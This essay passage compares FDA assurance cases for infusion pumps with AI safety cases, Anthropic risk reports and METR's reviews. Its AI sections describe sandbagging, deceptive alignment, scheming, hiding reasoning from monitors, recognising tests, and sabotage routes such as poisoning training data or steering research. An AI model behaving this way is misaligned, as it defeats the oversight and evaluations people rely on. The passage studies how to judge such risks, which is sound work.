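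A good case could probably take either form. Both can cover the same hazards, and a reviewer who knows only one could learn the other. But a mandatory template would commit a whole industry to one form before anyone had compared how well reviewers find flaws in each.

FDA chose a looser arrangement. In its guidance, FDA tells manufacturers that every newly developed pump should have its own safety case but doesn't prescribe a format. It encourages them to reuse high-level argument patterns if they check that the old argument applies to the new pump.

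Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge that a template "always opens the door for 'mindless compliance'". They expect the evidence requirements and acceptance criteria to reduce it, because a developer still has to obtain the details of its own product. Those checks should catch a company that leaves part of the template blank or supplies a weak test. They might not catch a new hazard that the template omits, and a company that copies the argument has little reason to look for one.

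There is little evidence for the benefits. In discussing this, Wassyng and colleagues describe approved pumps in which a buffer overflow led to patients' deaths. A buffer overflow occurs when software writes more data to an area of memory than that area can hold. Commercial programs can easily find such errors by examining the code without running it, and the FDA's final guidance recommends this kind of analysis. Wassyng and colleagues restate the recommendation as a small assurance case. Its claim is that the software has no common errors of this type, and its evidence is a report showing that no such errors found by the analysis remain unresolved.

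The example shows that a regulator can ask for evidence more clearly by stating the claim the evidence should support. But an ordinary checklist could also tell manufacturers to analyse their code, and might have prevented the same deaths. Wassyng and colleagues didn't compare reviewers who used a template with reviewers who didn't, or pumps developed with and without one. They accept that much more work is needed to establish whether their approach is feasible and effective.

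### The results of FDA's recommendation

The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* describes a pilot with 30 submissions that the agency received between April 2010 and August 2012. The FDA found that assurance cases led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn submissions. Manufacturers took longer to answer the FDA's questions, and the FDA's own review time didn't change significantly.

Weinstock and Goodenough had hoped that reviewers would work faster and more accurately. The pilot produced no evidence that they worked faster, and it didn't measure their accuracy. FDA's summary gives no figures for any of these effects and doesn't say which submissions it used for comparison. More clearances could mean that companies designed better pumps, that they explained good pumps better, or that well-organised arguments made reviewers less suspicious. To distinguish these explanations, FDA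 would have needed to know which pumps deserved clearance, for example by planting flaws in some test submissions.

The amount of work required is also in dispute. In its 2014 statement, FDA estimated that a manufacturer would need about 112 hours to prepare an assurance case. One commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, or ten hours for each of the 56 hazards in the draft guidance. Another commenter, who had developed the industry's template, surveyed manufacturers and found an average of 12.83 months of work for one person. At 160 hours a month, that is about 2,050 hours, or 18 times FDA's estimate.

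Much of the gap comes from what each side counted. FDA left out work that other rules already required, such as finding the hazards and deciding how to control them. It also set the survey aside because the commenter hadn't explained the method or said how many hours were in a month. Still, the commenter expected the hours to be significant even with a template, so a shared structure seems to save only part of the work. In The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*, FDA's Chapman said the need to prepare these cases was slowing submissions.

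There is little evidence of how reviewers judged the cases. In the final guidance, FDA draws on its experience of reviewing them to recommend a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete. It also asks companies that use their own format to add a summary to help reviewers navigate the case, which is consistent with the complaint by Wassyng and colleagues about one-off structures. FDA's reviewers also compare a manufacturer's claims with reports about pumps already in use. Chapman (2015), in *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*, discussed the evidence the guidance calls for but gave no data on reviewers' decisions. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether FDA's reviewers used the Software Engineering Institute's example, the Open PCA Pump or TIR38, or whether any of these resources made verdicts more consistent.

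FDA tells manufacturers in the guidance that past safety cases "are useful as examples". But the cases it receives are as confidential as the rest of a 510(k), and in 2014 it had no plans to publish or tabulate them. Its files of real arguments, with its decisions on the pumps they describe, are the closest medicine has come to a library of reference cases. An established manufacturer can learn from its own earlier submissions, while a new one has only the imaginary pumps to learn from. Even if the law allowed FDA to release its files, its decisions wouldn't reliably show which assurance cases were good, because it decides on the whole submission and may clear a pump despite a poor assurance case.

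It is not known whether the assurance cases made pumps safer. FDA wanted the guidance to reduce recalls and adverse events, but there appears to be no published evaluation of whether it did. FDA began inspecting pump manufacturers in November 2011, covering all 20 companies then registered and making pumps, and reports that the inspections have found improvement. But those companies were correcting faults in response to the inspections, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of assurance cases.

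Errors in using pumps remain common. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* cites a study that found errors in as many as 60 per cent of infusions. Some of these, such as incomplete labels and expired drugs, had little to do with the pump's design. The figure also can't be compared with the 56,000 reports from before the guidance. A fair evaluation would compare pumps cleared with and without an assurance case, allowing for how often hospitals used each model and how carefully they reported problems.

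In January 2011, FDA announced that it would evaluate assurance cases as part of strengthening the whole 510(k) programme, with pumps as the first test. But the final guidance covers only infusion pumps, and FDA doesn't appear to have made the same general recommendation for other devices. A note that FDA added to the guidance after June 2023 updates its advice on software documents but leaves the section on assurance cases in place. The examples have been used more widely than the recommendation. TIR38 is meant for medical devices in general, and SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which isn't specific to medicine, uses a hypothetical insulin pump to show how arguments about risk and confidence fit together.

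## The AI safety cases and hazard analyses that could serve as references

The FDA keeps the real safety arguments for infusion pumps confidential, but AI developers have begun to publish some of theirs. Since October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released several long arguments that its models pose little catastrophic risk, and outside reviewers have published verdicts on them. These are the closest thing AI has to reference cases. The other public material is mainly templates, sketches for imagined models and a few worked examples, which can teach an auditor how an argument fits together but not whether a particular one is good enough.

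### A template for arguing that a model can't hack

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too poor at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. The team worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). They use an inability argument, which relies on what the model can't do even without safeguards. They chose this kind of argument because it is the simplest, and because developers already rely on it, often without saying so, when they treat a model's poor test score as reassuring.

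The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable", because nobody could yet reliably translate test scores into a numerical risk. They also leave it to others to weigh the risk against the model's benefits. The next level down consists of risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert" who, with the model's help, might find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice can.

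To test this safely, the developer uses capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. Each step of the argument depends on something that the developer has to justify or assume:

| Step | Claim | What the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| From overall cyber risk to risk models | The model can't help with the easiest known attacks | A model that can't help with easy attacks can't help with harder ones either |
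| From a risk model to puzzles | A model that fails the puzzles can't help with the real attack | The puzzles require the same skills as the attack, and the pass mark separates non-experts from apprentices |
| From puzzles to test results | The model scored below the pass mark | The testers drew out everything the model can do, and it didn't underperform on purpose |
| From known attacks to new ones | New kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | The developer would notice and stop them in time |

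The assumption about easy and hard attacks looks shaky. It would be a fair inference about a person, but a model might save an expert weeks on one difficult step while being useless to a novice, who can't tell when it is wrong. An auditor should probably ask for a test with expert users even if the novices did badly.

The pass mark matters just as much. Suppose apprentices solve 40 per cent of the puzzles, while non-experts solve 10 per cent alone and 30 per cent with the model. The developer can claim success, since the model's users still do worse than apprentices. But if those apprentices were unusually good, and ordinary ones solve only 25 per cent, the claim fails. Goemans and colleagues want developers to measure such baselines by experiment, and they admit that volunteers may not behave like real attackers. They also warn that testers under commercial pressure may choose puzzles the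 model does badly on.

A low score may also reflect weak testing. To get a fairer result, testers can give the model tools, try many prompts and train it further on examples of successful hacking (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning should also make it harder for a model to hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning isn't certain to work, because the examples may be poor and a hostile state may have better ones. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. An auditor today would want evidence for that claim, since newer models can do more than the template assumed.

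Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions have no evidence behind them. One is that careless testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. A developer could fill every gap in the template with good data and still depend on that assumption. As an exercise, a trainer could give auditors a completed copy and ask which claims lack evidence.

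### Two schools judge the same claim

The template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones, which together cover every attack by definition, but "novel" therefore includes whatever nobody thought to test. For novel attacks, the developer offers as evidence that it watches for them, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the model offline quickly.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, criticised this claim for resting directly on evidence. They quote it as a claim of "no risk", though Goemans and colleagues want monitoring to ensure only that novel attacks pose no *unacceptable* risk. The criticism still holds in substance, because the evidence shows only that the developer would react to a new attack. Concluding that the risk is acceptable requires a further claim that the reaction would come before serious harm.

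Goemans and colleagues had noticed the problem themselves. They list as defeaters that harm could spread faster than the developer can respond, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product, but they answer neither. People from two traditions therefore found nearly the same weakness, which one group recorded as an open doubt and the other saw as a missing piece of argument. The two communities rarely judge the same few lines in print, and a library could publish the exchange with a verdict that the reasoning is incomplete and that evidence about response times might complete it.

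Feakins and colleagues' larger complaint is that AI researchers rely on the reputation of safety cases without adopting most of the methods. If none of the methods carry over, they argue, the record of safety cases in other industries gives no reason to write them for AI. They also object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", which would cover only the first and largest stage of a model's training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

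Their own case study reworks existing sketches. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events come under this claim. In the first, the model can help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

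Feakins and colleagues also work through the weapons hazard step by step. The training data contains dangerous information that the developer can't fully remove, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Finally, whoever owns the risk decides whether to accept that training on human feedback also makes the model flatter its users more.

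A reviewer can see from this which control is supposed to address which weakness, which a list of test scores wouldn't show. But the example doesn't show how much risk remains. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research that deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own goals, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. If a 1 per cent rate carried over to a million real tasks, there would still be 10,000 cases of scheming, so a reviewer would need to know how closely the tests resembled ordinary use. The case study is a better organised sketch, but it takes its evidence from published research rather than one model's records, so it can't establish that any particular model is safe.

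### Sketches and cases for whole systems

Buhl and colleagues published a safety case sketch in 2024 for a current, publicly available model. They divided the top claim into capabilities that the model must not have, and offered tests as evidence that it didn't have them. They state that they do not claim such a case would be sufficient or sound, so the sketch lacks the verdict that a reference case would have.

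Inability arguments stop working once a model is capable enough to cause harm. The example case for misuse safeguards by Clymer and colleagues (2025) covers this situation. An imaginary developer measures how much effort testers need to get round its safeguards, then estimates how far the same effort would deter real attackers. A reviewer could accept every measurement and still doubt that paid testers are comparable to criminals. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* points out that a developer relying on safeguards against misuse must still show that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

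*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the whole system instead of the model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The scheme links four arguments, which cover ethical trade-offs, the wider system, any model built for a single purpose, and any general-purpose model. One example is an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. The clinical claim is that it won't needlessly recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. The technical claim is that training penalised the model for such recommendations. A reviewer can trace one claim to the other and check that the clinical and technical teams meant the same thing.

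Habli and colleagues object that most work on frontier safety cases considers a model's capabilities apart from any particular use. They argue that a model that explains how to make a pathogen doesn't cause harm alone, because somebody also needs the motive and the resources. That seems right, but it helps less with a public chatbot than with a hospital tool, because the hospital knows its patients and staff, whereas a chatbot's developer may have to assume that some user has both. The BIG argument is therefore a better starting point for reference cases about products with a defined use.

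*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's national science agency, offers reusable templates and four argument patterns. The patterns cover abilities discovered only in testing, comparison with an existing process when there is no agreed right answer, changes to a model after approval, and decisions that depend on a threshold. The paper applies the framework to an AI system that evaluates tenders, which are companies' bids for government contracts.

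Tenders are a useful subject because the danger is ordinary and the right answer is often disputed. Lee and colleagues note that developers in this position tend to argue that the AI is no worse than what it replaces. Suppose the officials who used to score the bids wrongly rejected one good bid in ten, and the AI does the same, but the officials' mistakes affected all kinds of company while the AI's affect only small ones. The error rate is the same, but the harm is different. An auditor who had worked through this example would know to ask who the errors affect. The tender case demonstrates the framework, though, and is not an independent finding that the system is safe enough.

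Lee and colleagues also propose a registry that would store verified safety cases and share them between agencies. This is close to a reference library, but if it held only verified cases, reviewers would never see the ones that failed.

### Anthropic's arguments and METR's verdicts

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR lists four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports up to November 2026.

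In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers went through sixteen claims and graded the reasoning and the information behind them. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant one raised real doubt about a claim, and a critical one would probably have changed the conclusion. The reviewers found no critical issues. They agreed with fourteen claims and mostly agreed with the other two. Here are five of the sixteen:

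| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Significant issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Significant issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| The risk that Opus 4 poisons future models' training data is small | Sufficient | Significant issue | Agree |
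| Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Significant issue | Significant issue | Agree |

The claim about hidden reasoning could be a reference case by itself. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and people or software can check that reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic argued that a model with a deceptive motive would have to work out how to hide the motive without writing anything down, which Anthropic considered very unlikely given the model's limited abilities. METR replied that the model might not need to work anything out, because training could have taught it to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning.

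Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is good evidence that an outside reviewer can improve an argument by asking questions, which an auditor who only reads the finished document can't do. The issue came up again in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report with a section on how much grading pressure reached the models' reasoning.

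METR had a related worry that Opus 4 might recognise when it was being tested, which would undermine the tests of its goals. METR still accepted the main conclusion because of the model's very limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models. Those reasons don't apply to a much more capable model, even if the developer repeats the argument word for word.

Some of the smaller objections would suit beginners. Anthropic cited how easily people can trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as evidence that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR called this barely any evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick. Anthropic also cited trials in which auditors found faults that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR was unimpressed because those faults were broad, common and easy to trigger. Flaws planted in a library of safety cases could have the same weakness.

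The argument that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than its predecessor relied partly on estimates of "effective compute", a measure of computing power that accounts for better algorithms. METR saw these estimates but couldn't verify them. It also planned to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's written answers, to catch misrepresentations, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account raised no substantial inconsistencies.

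Two details make this review hard to use as a verdict key. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some issues in between. Anthropic's earlier draft would be better training material because it had more faults, but only the corrected report is public. METR also agrees in its summary that the risk is "low", but later agrees that it is "very low". Anthropic treats these as different ratings, and it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

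### Weak arguments for conclusions the reviewers accepted

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, first the version of 11 February and then a revised version from 3 March. It agreed that the risk was very low but considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, also relies on the model having been in use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but an auditor deciding whether to allow the release wouldn't have had it.

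METR's review of another Anthropic report is probably the most instructive for a judge. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and a single answer can matter in a small survey.

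METR also found that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but had missed the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research before then. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That absence is weak support, for the same reason as in the reply about tampering in the insulin pump case, but METR didn't rely on it alone.

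An auditor who called this argument adequate would be wrong, even though its conclusion about the model is true. A verdict key therefore needs an entry for whether the conclusion is true, as well as entries for the reasoning, the evidence and the remaining risk. METR reviewed both the original argument and an updated version, so a trainee could judge the original, see why it fell short and then judge whether the update fixes the problems.

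The dispute in November was about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true, since an early warning should come before the danger does. Reviewers therefore have to state which question their verdict answers, because the same evidence can show that risk is low and that a model has crossed the threshold.

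Outsiders can't fully retrace how that verdict was reached. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

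Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less access for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review for METR was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the company's checks. This sort of review has an advantage for training because the trainee can judge nearly the same text as the expert. When the expert has had more access, a trainee might disagree only because she hasn't seen the evidence.

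The verdicts are also mostly favourable. METR reviewed the two sabotage reports and the two sections on automated research, and agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. Auditors who learned only from those four would practise finding weak arguments, but not recognising a model that is too dangerous to release.

### Four moderate reasons and one strong claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a more elaborate argument about misalignment, with eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Four smaller claims support it. Experience with earlier models and the company's tests of these models each make such misalignment unlikely. Experiments with training designed to go wrong and the training these models actually received each make it somewhat unlikely.

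Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if, like the airliner's two hydraulic supplies, they don't share a cause of failure. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could defeat more than one of these reasons at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A reviewer should therefore ask how many of the four reasons would survive if that were true. The experience with earlier models might not, for example, because it may have come partly from similar tests.

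*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how the company retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after it discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. An argument from before the discovery could make a good reference case, because it relied on a safeguard with a fault that nobody had planted. The answer key would have to be fair to reviewers who accepted the argument, since they couldn't have known about the gap. But they could have asked for proof that the classifiers were running everywhere they were supposed to.

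### Looking for hazards in AI systems

All of these arguments assume that somebody has listed the right dangers. Goemans and colleagues suggest STPA, the method from MIT that treats accidents as failures of control, as one way to support a claim that a developer has identified the major risks. They don't apply STPA themselves.

The pilot report contains a more developed hazard list, with nine pathways by which a model could contribute to a later catastrophe. They include sabotaging safety research, planting weaknesses in code to help later models, leaking information to harm the developer, and influencing decisions inside a major government. METR agreed that each pathway contributed little risk but found gaps in the analysis. For two of the pathways, Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided that sabotage would be complicated. Poisoning training data might be easy at a company with no precautions,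 so the difficulty depends on precautions that the report should describe.

METR also thought that Anthropic had focused too much on whether a model could spoil an experiment or code, and not enough on whether it could steer a team towards the wrong research. STPA might help analysts avoid this kind of omission, because it requires them to ask what information each decision-maker relies on. For example, a research manager might read a model's summaries before deciding which safety projects to continue. The unsafe action would be the manager cancelling a project that would have worked, and a possible cause is that the summary left out the project's best result, which could happen even if the model wrote no faulty code.

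By August 2026, one of the eight main claims in Anthropic's misalignment argument was that its list of threats was sufficient. The FDA recommends something similar for pumps.

Someone also has to check that the controls work. METR reports that in early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with someone from Redwood Research, that also found vulnerabilities. A reviewer could not have found them just by reading a claim that "monitoring would catch this."

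### Starting a library without an adequate frontier case

The main objection to building a library now is that, as Buhl and colleagues wrote for AISI in 2025, nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. This seems to conflict with AISI's stated belief, when it published the cyber template, that it was possible to write safety cases for current systems. The two statements are compatible if the objection applies only to full cases, because AISI described the template as part of a case. A full case would also have to cover matters such as the company's safety culture and whether its staff have the right training.

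A partial case can have a firm verdict if its claim is narrow enough. METR could judge whether Opus 4 was reliable at complex tasks without deciding whether Anthropic was a well-run company. But readers may mistake a pass on one part for a pass on the whole system. Goemans and colleagues point out that several risks that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together.

Reference cases could also include simple ones about weak models. AISI considers the inability template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, and thinks confidence in it should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold. An editor could write the same argument for three models that score 10, 60 and 95 per cent of the threshold. Nearly all reviewers should accept the first version if the rest of the argument is sound, and their answers to the third would show how much margin each reviewer requires.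 However, reviewers who judge cases about weak models well may still struggle with cases about strong ones, where they have to consider whether the model is deceiving its testers.

Cases written to fail largely avoid the objection. An expert has to accept every part of an argument to judge it adequate, but needs only one fatal flaw to reject it. An editor could complete the cyber template for an imaginary model but leave out how well apprentices do on the puzzles, which would make the pass mark meaningless. Experts who disagree about how to prove a frontier model safe should still agree that this argument fails.

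According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Failing cases might also help with this worry, because they would at least give people practice at finding the flaw in an argument rather than defending it.

The library would still need some arguments that should pass, and for now most of those would have to make modest claims about weak models or about one part of a system.

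## Building a reference case and comparing a new case with it

One modest claim about a weak model is enough to show what an entry in the library would contain and how a reviewer would use it. The entry needs the safety case itself and whatever another reviewer would need in order to challenge the verdict. Most of these fields already exist in ordinary practice, although usually in separate documents that the public can't read:

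| Field | Contents | Existing practice or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| System and use | The exact version, its tools, its users and the setting | Existing |
| Hazard analysis | The ways the system could cause harm, with causes and consequences | Existing |
| Argument | The claims and the reasoning that connects them | Existing |
| Evidence | The results, and how the testers got them | Existing, but often confidential |
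| Known defeaters | Each serious doubt, marked as answered, accepted or open | Existing in some methods |
| Verdict and reasons | Separate entries for the reasoning, the evidence, the remaining risk and whether the conclusion is true | Written verdicts exist, and METR grades reasoning and information separately, but the full set is a proposal |
| Dissents | Which reviewers disagreed, and why | Proposal |
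| Limits of application | The changes that would put a system outside the verdict | Proposal, with a partial precedent in railways |
| Expiry date | When the verdict lapses unless someone renews it | Proposal |

Some evaluators already end their work with a short written verdict. NCC Group (2024), a security consultancy, describes a statement that begins "I judge the proposed system to be" and ends with a choice such as "adequately safe" or "unsafe". A verdict key would add the reasons for that choice.

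European law requires the independent assessor of a railway change to report the scope and limitations of the assessment, so that readers know what the assessor checked. A reference case would need to include the same information, and also state how far a different system can depart from the original before the verdict stops applying to it.

Developers should already have much of the information needed to build a reference case. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But they only have to publish high-level summaries, and only when these are needed to reduce risks. Anyone building a library of reference cases would therefore have to persuade companies to release more, or write their own cases.

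Listing the defeaters probably takes the most imagination. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests searching for them in stages. The team that wrote the case attacks it first, for example by supposing it has failed and asking for the most likely reason. Colleagues who didn't help write it go next, followed by outsiders, and the team revises the case after each stage. The paper compares this to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence largely correct each other. The comparison is a little generous, because a prosecutor can often compel people to produce evidence, while an outside challenger usually sees only what the developer chooses to show.

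### Names for flaws

Two reviewers can find the same flaw and describe it so differently that nobody notices they agree. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, tried to give safety engineers a common vocabulary. They found eight public safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers then read each one separately and marked every step that seemed faulty:

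| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

This is rare direct evidence about people who read the same safety case. Both reviewers had noticed only eight of the 45 flaws they finally agreed on. These figures overstate the disagreement, because the first case repeats one faulty inference many times, and reviewer A marked only the first few instances while reviewer B marked them all. But each reviewer also marked two passages in that case as ambiguous, and they chose different ones. Greenwell and colleagues wanted to collect flaws rather than measure agreement, so they didn't ask either reviewer for an overall verdict.

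They combined their findings with five general lists of fallacies to produce 33 fallacies in eight groups. At first they sorted the fallacies by whether an argument's premises were relevant, acceptable and sufficient, but they gave that up because a reviewer would have to know what was wrong with an argument before looking up the fallacy. The final groups mostly follow the kind of argument, so a reviewer who sees statistics can turn to the mathematical fallacies, which include using samples that are too small or unrepresentative.

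AI auditors are likely to need the entry on fallacious composition. Both reviewers found this fallacy in the whole-airspace case, which based its claim that the airspace was safe on the safety of each region and did not account for aircraft that pass from one region's controllers to another's. A developer who tests several AI agents separately and then lets them work together could make the same mistake.

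Another fallacy is arguing from ignorance, or supporting a claim by pointing out that nobody has evidence against it, as in the reply about tampering in the insulin pump example. The definition excludes arguments backed by a thorough search for such evidence.

Many reasons for doubt are not mistakes in logic. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted defeaters into seven categories, using six safety arguments from ten papers. Their examples concern small drones. The AI equivalents in the last column are invented:

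| Category | Drone example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Two one-minute flights show that the battery will last eight minutes | Failure on ten puzzles shows that a model can't hack anything |
| Context | A strong wind drains the battery | A customer connects the model to a new tool |
| Validity of evidence | The wind tests left out turbulence | The testers didn't try fine-tuning |
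| Requirements | The diagnostics don't cover the communications system | The safety rules don't cover models that work together |
| Structure | The ground station has no backup transmitter | One filter screens every request, with no second check |
| Adversary | Someone jams the signal | Someone steals the model's weights |
| Uncertainty | Something nobody foresaw confuses the obstacle detector | The model has an ability that nobody thought to test |

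Gohar and colleagues group the logical fallacies by relevance, acceptability and sufficiency. They credit this grouping to Greenwell and colleagues, who had already abandoned it. A library would have to choose one version of the labels.

Some examples are also doubtful. Gohar and colleagues illustrate the gambler's fallacy, the belief that independent past events change the odds of the next one, with the claim that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. But those flights are evidence of safety. If they are typical, they put the failure rate below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. An auditor who learned the label from this example might throw out good test results. A verdict key should therefore include a sentence of explanation next to every label.

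Neither list comes with proof that it helps reviewers. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and engineers. Gohar and colleagues left user studies to future work and warned that fixed categories could discourage analysts from looking for new kinds of defeater.

A similar resource exists for the arguments themselves. In *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue*, Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz (2017) examined 31 sources and selected 45 argument patterns that engineers can copy into an online tool. They left out patterns that seemed tied to one industry. The collection includes "At Least As Safe Argument", for comparing one system with another, and "Diverse Argument".

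To try it out, they rebuilt parts of the assurance case for Kansas State University's generic painkiller pump. The original case had about 750 elements and no explicit patterns. One pattern required definitions of the pump's intended use and environment, and they found the original had neither. So a pattern can expose an omission, at least when its users already know the subject. The trial didn't test whether reviewers judged the new version more accurately.

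A library could tag each reference case with the patterns it uses. A reviewer assessing an "at least as safe" argument could then look up one that succeeded and one that failed. Greenwell and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the writer has filled in a pattern properly and left out no evidence, and the two examples would show them what to check.

### Whether to put a number on confidence

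The many techniques proposed for calculating confidence in an argument may not be reliable enough for the verdict key to include a figure such as 83 per cent. Researchers usually rate each piece of evidence and combine the ratings on the way up to the top claim. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these techniques for NASA and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results.

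In one example, a system has 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers have dealt with one of them is almost worthless. The technique still gives the safety claim a score of 0.765 out of 1, compared with 0.801 when the evidence for that hazard is good. If the analyst describes the first 19 hazards as a single hazard, the score drops to 0.079, even though the system and the evidence are the same.

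In another example, an analyst's confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, but confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90 to 86 per cent.

The proposers had little evidence that their techniques worked. One team had 31 Master's students rate steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student rated the same conclusion twice, the ratings typically differed by between 0.6 and 1 point. Graydon and Holloway found the results encouraging but pointed out that the team had used the same data to set up the technique and to test it. They concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service until strong evidence shows that their results are trustworthy.

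AI raises a further difficulty. Barrett and colleagues applied two methods to a fragment of the template for arguing that a model can't hack. The fragment has seven parts, all of which must hold. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the whole, they needed about 99.3 per cent in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

They doubted that anyone could be so sure of claims about the future, such as the claim that a company would take its model offline within a day.

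Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the ratings more reproducible. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play experts such as economists and policy analysts. Each copy estimated how likely each defeater was, was shown the others' answers and estimated again. Their average estimate was a 19 per cent chance that a model would scheme its way past fine-tuning, and ten runs of the exercise gave similar answers. But copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, and repeatability doesn't show that an estimate is accurate. Graydon and Holloway observe that a technique would be perfectly repeatable if it always reported "medium" confidence.

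Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend a more limited use of numbers. They had proposed the two methods that Barrett and colleagues used, but no longer recommend either for general use because confidence keeps falling as levels are added to the argument, almost regardless of its content. In their new method, reviewers first decide whether the logic holds, then deal with the defeaters, and only then calculate confidence. The formula depends on how the sub-claims are related, so two different kinds of test for the same fault can increase confidence.

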